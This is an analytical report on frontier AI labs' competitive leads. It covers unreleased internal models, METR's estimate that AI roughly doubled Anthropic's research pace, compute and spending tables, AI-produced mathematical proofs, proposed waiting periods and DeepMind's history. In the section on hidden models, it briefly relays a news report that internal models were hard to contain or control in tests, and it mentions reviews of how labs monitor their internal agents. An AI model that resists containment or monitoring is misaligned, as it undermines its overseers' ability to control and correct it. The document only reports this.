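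Release schedules alone can produce a lead. Claude Fable 5.2's clear lead on the ECI in November lasted only the eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Nobody trains and tests such a model in eight days, so OpenAI must have had something close to GPT-6.2 Astra when Fable 5.2 came out. By the same reasoning, Anthropic must have had something close to Fable 5.2 at the end of October, when GPT-6 Astra still held the public record. Both companies therefore probably had models about five points above that record, which is a little over four months of progress. Anthropic may have led for those eight days only because it released its model first.

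Companies can also have commercial reasons to delay releasing a model. thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, that the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 is a reason to hold such a model back. And a lab can get more out of a model than its customers can. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. The figure is very loose, but if it is even roughly right, a lab would keep an internal advantage after releasing all its models.

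The most dramatic account, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If the companies did that, public rankings would no longer track the most capable models at all. But "far more powerful" is hard to convert into points or months, and Axios didn't rank Anthropic and OpenAI against each other.

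### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measurements exist for only one company, Anthropic. It invited METR, the group that developed the time horizon metric, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published the results on 5 November 2026. A team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free.

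The data included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Model 4 may be Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four days after METR's report. The dates fit, but this is a guess.

METR compared the models on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic calculates it from internal as well as public benchmarks, so an AECI score cannot be set beside a score from Epoch's table. The growth rate is still informative. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before October 2025 and how fast they had risen since, and divided the second rate by the first. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, who redrew METR's graph in several ways, gives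 the recent trend as about 29 points a year. METR's ratio then implies an earlier rate of about 15:

acceleration = rate since October 2025 / earlier rate ≈ 29 / 15 ≈ 1.9

Anthropic thus made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The 95% confidence interval for this speedup is 1.5 to 2.8 times. Drawing also on the interviews and other data, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding a little more credible.

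### How the unreleased models changed the estimate

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models. METR got a higher figure, 1.9, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, multiplying it by 1.9 instead of 1.7 gives growth of about 29 points a year instead of 26. After a year, the difference would be about three points, or five to six weeks of progress at the higher rate.

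The estimate depends at least as much on how the analyst handles the data:

| Data or method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate, with them | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
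| dprkay's fit with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

The extra models did not overturn the earlier figure, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. They were more useful for telling a single jump from a lasting change of pace. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year and a new model lands 5 points above the old trend line. Models half a year later will still be about 5 points above that line if this was a one-off jump, but 12.5 points above it if growth has doubled to 30 points a year. The released models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos. thezvi argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but gets a good fit from a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

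METR's graph also gives a rough idea of how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the graph as two released models, and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At 29 points a year, this is about three weeks of progress. dprkay interprets each pair as two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the comparison measures how much stronger the unreleased version was, but not any delay before release. The total gap between what Anthropic had and what the public could use was probably larger.

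### How far to trust the assessment

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Employees said the models mainly assist researchers and contribute less by working on their own.

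The staff surveys give a far larger number, and METR was right to put little weight on it. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

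That second problem can be large. If a project spends half its time on people's work and half waiting for training runs, doing the people's work 12 times faster cuts the total to 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 0.54, of the original time. The whole project is then only about 1.8 times as fast.

Earlier surveys had similar weaknesses. METR (2026) criticised one from Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and question framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain literally, to mean that AI would be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours' work in one, and judges this very unlikely.

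A bigger obstacle for outsiders is that they cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, though withholding the information also protects Anthropic's business, as he acknowledged. METR's own staff disagreed about how to read the evidence, so a reader who has to rely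 on their judgement has good reason to take the wide range of 1.3 to 3 seriously.

METR lists reasons why the true acceleration might be smaller. The AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually low, or its earlier scores too low, either of which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. However, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this conclusion.

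Companies may understate what their unreleased models can do. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such risks.

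### Why this does not put Anthropic first

METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving compared with its own past, but a lab can improve quickly while still behind. For example, a lab that gains 29 points a year and starts 10 points behind a rival that gains 14 a year would need eight months to catch up. Determining who is ahead would require measuring both labs' strongest internal models on the same scale at the same date.

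Anthropic may even have been repeating an earlier speed-up at OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI records by lab. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and its released models alone are enough to show this. The speed-up that METR found could then be a delayed effect of large-scale training for reasoning, and be due less to AI's help than METR believes.

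This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. OpenAI's faster growth after 2024 would already be part of the earlier rate, so the later rate would look less exceptional. METR offers two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The public evidence is not enough to show which explanation is right. nostalgebraist does agree that Anthropic is now moving faster than OpenAI and has caught up with it.

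No rival has had a matching review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but it examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies and did not compare the companies' rates of progress. According to METR's updates, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research finished another safety review in October, a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its internal agents.

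OpenAI's research may have sped up as well. dprkay estimates from a graph OpenAI published that spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. Heavy spending shows that the researchers find the models useful, but it is a poor measure of how fast the next model improves.

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* offers an informed outsider's guess that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. Engineering is only one part of research work, but taken with the public rankings, the guess is a weak reason to doubt that Google has a large secret lead.

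### Mathematical discoveries

Labs sometimes reveal the strength of an unreleased model by publishing what it has done. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square can form four such pairs, for instance, but arranging them as two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

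On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the major open problems in topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. The conjecture was that any smooth space that can be matched continuously with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without kinks. The model constructed counterexamples. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

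Two days earlier Google DeepMind had posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups. Number theorists use these groups to study factorisation in extended number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 and guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

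These results are in some ways better evidence of ability than benchmark scores. Benchmark answers can leak into training data, but nobody had these proofs beforehand. A serious error invalidates a long proof, so the systems must be able to reason at length and correct their mistakes. Each result sets a minimum for what its lab could do at the time. OpenAI had a model with exceptional mathematical ability by May, almost four months before it released GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on Epoch's mathematics index. The May result was therefore a good guide to the mathematical ability of OpenAI's next release.

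Inferring general capability from mathematical results is much less secure. Mathematics has unusually clear rules for what counts as success, which makes it well suited to training and automated checking, but few jobs share these features. These results are evidence of strong reasoning and problem solving, two of the ten faculties on DeepMind's list, but provide little evidence about learning on the job or dealing with people. GPT-6 Astra itself trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A proof can also depend heavily on the people who choose the problem and suggest an approach. Pagano's guidance makes it hard to know how much of the Cohen–Lenstra result Gemini 4 could have achieved alone.

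The results are even less useful for ranking the labs, because a lab can publish its successes and leave out its failures. Suppose two labs have equally good models, each with a 1% chance of solving any given famous problem. A lab that tries 20 problems has an 18% chance of solving at least one, while a lab that tries 200 has an 87% chance. The second lab would probably look far ahead. The amount of computing matters too, since one lab may have used a hundred times more on its proof than another.

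The four-dimensional Poincaré result settles a more famous question than one case of Cohen–Lenstra does, so it is reasonable to be more impressed by OpenAI's system and to rate its chances a little higher. But nobody knows whether either system would have failed on the other's problem.

### Evidence that would settle the order

The most useful addition would be a common test of internal models. On a fixed day, perhaps once a quarter, an outside evaluator would run each lab's strongest model, released or not, on the same private tasks with the same spending limit, and publish the scores with margins of error. Labs should accept this more readily than publishing the details Anthropic removed from METR's report, because a score shows how good a model is without showing how to build it. Some labs would still object, especially those that expected to come last.

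Labs could also publish the date they finished training each model. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-month delay before release corresponds to about 2.3 points of progress, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI was already briefing officials about Astra around the end of July, five weeks before its release. Without a similar date for Fable 5.1, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's internal lead that summer was larger or smaller than its public one. Each published date would have to be for the exact version tested, because labs often keep training a model after an early version is usable.

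Both kinds of evidence require outside evaluators at every leading lab, with the same access and redaction rules. McCandlish says that Anthropic has committed to having such evaluators inside the company. If Google and OpenAI did not do the same, the public would learn more about Anthropic but still not know how it ranks. Publishing scores and completion dates six months late would be a workable compromise. The figures would have little commercial value by then, but they would show which lab had been ahead and how often the public rankings had been wrong.

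## What lengthens or shortens a lead?

Money and computing power bring a lab to the front but have not been enough to keep it there. Anthropic has taken first place from OpenAI several times, apparently with less compute, and new methods have often spread between labs within months. Research automation, the use of AI models to develop better ones, could make leads last longer by letting the leader improve faster than its rivals. There is decent evidence that it speeds up research, but the leader would get more months ahead only if its rivals could not automate in the same way, and at least some are already trying.

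### Compute and money

Epoch AI measures a lab's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of simple arithmetic per second. The estimates below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
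| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's compute figure is the most reliable of the top three, because the company disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. Anthropic's figure is based mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in understating Anthropic's compute, but Epoch checked the memo against the data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic and found the two consistent. DeepMind's range is so wide that the lab may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

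Compute grows so fast that the gaps between labs are smaller than they look. OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic, but a lab that quadruples its compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, grows by that much in a little over three months. The order of the labs may also have changed since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than OpenAI's total stock in December 2025, though Google also rents TPUs to other companies.

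Spending on compute is easiest to compare for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their chips from cloud companies:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | About $50 billion planned | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |

In 2025 Anthropic spent as much as OpenAI had in 2024. Anthropic's spending is now quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. If OpenAI keeps to its plan and its spending grows steadily, its third-quarter spending works out to roughly $55 billion a year, compared with $40 billion for Anthropic. At those growth rates, Anthropic would catch up in a little over a year.

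Capital spending cannot be divided neatly between the labs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the year's AI investment by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, but these companies build for many customers and for their own products. Revenue is also difficult to compare. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI counted only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models. Google's revenue from Gemini is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

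Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion in all of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), which takes the second figure from Forbes. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. A lab doesn't have to pay for its compute out of current revenue, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute from growing.

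### Why Google's chips are not all DeepMind's

Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. DeepMind gets less than a third of that. Epoch's estimate for December 2025 has four steps:

1. Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents.
2. About 69% of them were up and running, or 3.42 million. The rest were still awaiting installation.
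3. Half of the running chips served Google's cloud business. About 35% of this half ran DeepMind's models for business customers, and much of the rest went to outside companies that rent chips, including Anthropic.
4. The other half served Google itself. DeepMind's research and consumer products took about 57% of this half, and advertising, translation, maps and other services took the rest.

DeepMind's share of the running chips was therefore:

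0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Multiplying 3.42 million by 0.46 gives about 1.6 million. Google has confirmed the even split between cloud and other uses, but the 35% and 57% are partly guesswork, and Epoch thinks DeepMind's share could be from a third to two thirds. Meta's lab gets about half of the company's running chips, mainly because Meta needs the rest to choose posts and ads for its users.

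Only part of a lab's compute is available for building its next model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute, the equivalent of some 900,000 H100s, for research and training, and the other half to answer users' requests. DeepMind may have had slightly more compute for research. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion that year on a budget item that consists mostly of shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google's own chips also probably cost it less than half of what cloud customers pay for comparable Nvidia chips. Epoch calls this weak evidence, because the Alphabet figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

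### Who has led with less

Having more compute has not reliably put a laboratory ahead. By Epoch's median estimates, DeepMind had 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and OpenAI had 386,000, yet DeepMind led the ECI for only 39 days of 2025. Anthropic led for about four months of 2024, though it ended that year with about 209,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of OpenAI's total. It entered 2026 with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute and took first place in June.

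Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* presents the argument that Anthropic would be at a disadvantage because it had underestimated the demand for compute. Anthropic did have to find more, and one of its suppliers is SpaceX, whose own AI lab makes Grok. A lab that is short of chips can therefore rent them even from a competitor, as long as the competitor prefers the income to using the chips itself.

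China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 was only 4.4 months behind the leading American models in July. Meta, by contrast, had far more compute than SpaceXAI and still trailed the leader by six points in April 2026.

Compute still matters. Every lab that has led the ECI since 2023 is among the three largest users of compute in Epoch's table. A lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute would probably struggle to lead for long, but a lab with half as much has managed it, so a twofold difference seems to matter less than how a lab uses its chips.

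### How an advantage spreads

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at Google Brain and then became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. He and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place on the ECI from GPT-4.

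Meta tried to buy the same effect in 2025. It hired researchers from its rivals and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new team more compute per researcher than any other lab had. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and it trailed the leader by roughly half as much as Llama 4 had a year earlier. The hiring probably helped Meta recover, but it has not yet put Meta in the lead.

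Published methods spread faster because rivals need only read them. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it, in 2018. Labs are now more careful about what they publish. Anthropic said it cut information "that could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's report. Safety research is a partial exception. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes publishing safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. This does little to reduce a leader's advantage if the methods don't make models more capable.

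A lab can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how it works. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than discovering independently how to get such answers. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States accused Chinese AI companies of copying models in this way on an industrial scale. The accusation doesn't show how much of the Chinese labs' progress came from copying. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a lab can protect its best model by keeping it to itself, but then it can't sell access to that model.

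Rivals can sometimes shorten a lead just by learning that something can be done. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them. Other labs could see that training a model to reason at length before answering worked, and could stop spending on less promising ideas. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. That is only a rough guide to how long such a secret lasts, because DeepSeek may have started before September or learned from other sources. DeepSeek then published its method and weights, so everyone else could build on them.

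Stealing a model's weights would close a lead even faster, because the thief would then have the model itself. Amodei wants stronger security for weights and research secrets, as well as a crackdown on distillation, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

### The argument for growing leads

So far these channels have kept leads short, but research automation might lengthen them. A lab with the best model can use it to develop the next one, which will be better at research, and so on. Anthropic makes this case to investors in its share filing, which describes internal use of Claude as "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position" (quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*).

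The gap between two labs grows only while the leader is improving faster. Suppose lab A is two months ahead of lab B, and both have been improving at the same pace. If one unit is the progress each lab made in a month, A starts two units ahead. Then a new model doubles A's pace. Over the next eight months, A gains 16 units and B gains 8, so the gap grows from 2 units to 10. If B instead gets a similar model and doubles its own pace two months after A did, the gap stops growing at 4 units.

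| Months since A sped up | Gap if B stays slow | Gap if B speeds up after two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 |

The lead in the last column has doubled in units but hasn't grown in calendar time. Both labs now cover two units a month, so B reaches A's current position in two months, as it would have at the start. If B stays slow, the calendar lag grows. After eight months B has reached 8 units, which A passed five months earlier.

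The same holds if every new model speeds up research further. Let f(t) be the level that B reaches at time t. If A follows the same path two months earlier, its level is f(t + 2), and the gap is:

f(t + 2) − f(t)

This gap in capability widens as progress accelerates, but B is always two months behind. A feedback loop can therefore make the leader's advantage in capability much larger without making it last any longer. Who builds the first proto-AGI depends on the two-month lead. The wider gap matters more for what the winner could do with the system before anyone else had one.

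The lead lengthens only if better models substantially speed up research, a shortage of compute does not cancel the gain, and rivals lack models that are about as useful.

### Does more code mean more research?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the first condition. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. As Infobae notes, the filing doesn't define a contribution. It also doesn't state how much of the code went into use without human changes. Anthropic also benefits from these figures as advertising for Claude Code, one of its main products.

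A second figure is more useful because it covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level on an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

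Claude can lead a quarter of the work without making the whole a quarter faster, since the tasks it leads may be the easiest or the least urgent. Anthropic also based its estimate of Claude's share on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating.

Coding is only part of research, which also includes choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. Economists have a standard way to combine two kinds of work:

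research output = C^s × N^(1 − s)

Here C is the amount of code and N the amount of other work, both relative to their levels before AI, and s is the share of their time researchers used to spend on coding. In Anthropic's earlier figures, code per person had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If s is one half and other work hasn't changed, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

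The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, for instance by letting a team run ten rough experiments when it has no time to plan one good one. If every experiment needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, the gain would be smaller. Even instant coding would only free up the half of the day that researchers used to spend on it, so they could at most double their other work and their output. Most of an eightfold increase in code would be surplus, because they could use only twice as much as before.

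Some of the extra code is probably unnecessary. AI models tend to write longer programs than people do for the same task, and people take on projects they would once have skipped because code is now easier to produce. If AI code is twice as long as it needs to be, the real increase is fourfold and research output doubles. If half of what remains contributes nothing, research output grows only 1.4-fold. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These numbers make it plausible that individual researchers' output has doubled, but they don't prove it.

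### Whether compute and rivals cancel the gain

Faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Todd cites an estimate from spring 2026 that AI had made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, and calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. If the relation is a power law, the exponent is:

ln 1.2 / ln 1.6 ≈ 0.39

Multiplying research output by 2.8 would then multiply the pace of progress by about 1.5, and quadrupling output would multiply it by about 1.7. The 1.5-fold increase is below METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has risen 1.9-fold, but that estimate includes gains from causes other than AI.

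*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives a more optimistic view of the bottleneck. It attributes about half of recent AI progress to software (better training methods, data and tools) and the other half to more compute. It suggests that AI able to do all the research could speed up software progress perhaps tenfold. If the contribution from compute stayed the same, total progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times as fast. Expensive experiments, diminishing returns and the need to retrain each new model from scratch could all prevent this, though the presentation treats none of them as decisive. Better software also eases the compute shortage directly. For example, Anthropic credits Claude with finding ways to train and run models on less compute.

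One lab's results can jump simply because it trained a much larger model. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. An unusually big training run brings progress sooner than it would otherwise have come, but a lab can't make its models five times larger every few months.

Academics outside the companies are often more doubtful. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". He is right that they have a commercial reason to talk this way. But METR measured the speed-up from benchmark scores rather than the companies' predictions, so commercial motives alone don't explain it.

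The third condition is the weakest. OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, according to Epoch AI, and the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about level on the ECI in late November. For these two labs, the example's last column is more realistic. Google's case is less certain. If AI speeds up engineering less at DeepMind than at the other two, as one informed outsider has guessed, Google could stay slow for a time, and its lag would also grow in calendar time.

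### What a waiting period would do to a leader

Labs sometimes shorten their own leads on purpose. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will itself wait 14 days and has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

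The proposed wait is long compared with past leads. Record-setting models after GPT-4 held the lead for a median of 48 days. GPT-6 Astra led for 67 days and Claude Fable 5 for 86, so a 90-day wait would have outlasted both leads.

A lab could still make progress during the wait by using its previous model. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the lab does in 60 days with the old model what it could have done in 50 with the new one, so a 60-day wait sets it back 10 days. A 14-day wait would set it back a little over two days.

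Each delayed model also delays its successors, so the losses add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait postponed it by 37. Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain a year or two. The forecast depends on one forecasting model's assumptions, but its delays are short because the previous AI model is nearly as good as the delayed one, and that would hold in many other forecasting models.

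What happens to the order of the labs depends on who has to wait. In the two-lab example, a two-month wait would cover the whole of A's lead:

| Rule | A speeds up | B speeds up | A's lead afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wait | Month 0 | Month 2 | 2 months |
| Both labs wait two months | Month 2 | Month 4 | 2 months |
| Only A waits two months | Month 2 | Month 2 | 1 month |

A rule that binds both labs slows them equally and leaves the lead in months unchanged, but a rule that binds only the leader halves the lead, because both labs speed up on the same day. A law's wording could easily determine which kind of rule it is. Anthropic's commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), applies to each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used that phrase, a follower whose new model only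 matched the leader's might not have to wait. An American law would not bind Chinese labs in any case, which is one reason Amodei combines the proposal with tighter controls on chip exports.

Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would shorten its lead by about a week in the same example. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, considers the commitment almost worthless for safety. Postponing the training run probably sets Anthropic back more. Six weeks amount to 1.6 ECI points at the recent rate of progress, although researchers can use the extra time to improve the run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start.

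Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos from the public between February and June. Its lead looked smaller to customers and in public rankings. But Anthropic's researchers could use the model during those months, so the company gave up sales and publicity but kept the help that Mythos could provide in building its successor. A waiting period on internal use would remove that help while still letting the lab sell the model.

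## What did Google's ownership change at DeepMind?

Google gave DeepMind more money and computing power than the lab could have counted on alone, and over twelve years it took away most of the lab's independence. Google's ownership changed the research surprisingly little in the first nine years. After ChatGPT came out, Google merged the lab with its own AI team, moved researchers onto Gemini and, according to press reports, restricted what they could publish. Rival labs also turned to language models and became more secretive during that period, so ownership probably explains only part of the change.

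### The sale in 2014

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business. Google bought the lab in 2014. AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) puts the price at about $650 million, based on reports from the time.

Much of what is known about the negotiations comes from the founders. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis for his 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. *Google's Nobel Prize-Winning AI Chief*, an article about the book, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg offered more money than Google did but, over dinner, seemed just as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI.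 Hassabis wanted a buyer who saw AI as more than one technology among many, and chose Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He also expected the AI race to come down to funding. This is Hassabis's own recollection twelve years later, and it flatters him. Still, taking the lower offer makes sense if the founders wanted more than a high price.

DeepMind's founders did set other conditions. Time magazine reported in 2024 that Google had promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. The terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell how binding these promises were.

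The ethics board accomplished very little. Google never named its members. The New York Times reported that the board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and it apparently never met again. Four months later Musk helped found OpenAI, which became DeepMind's main rival.

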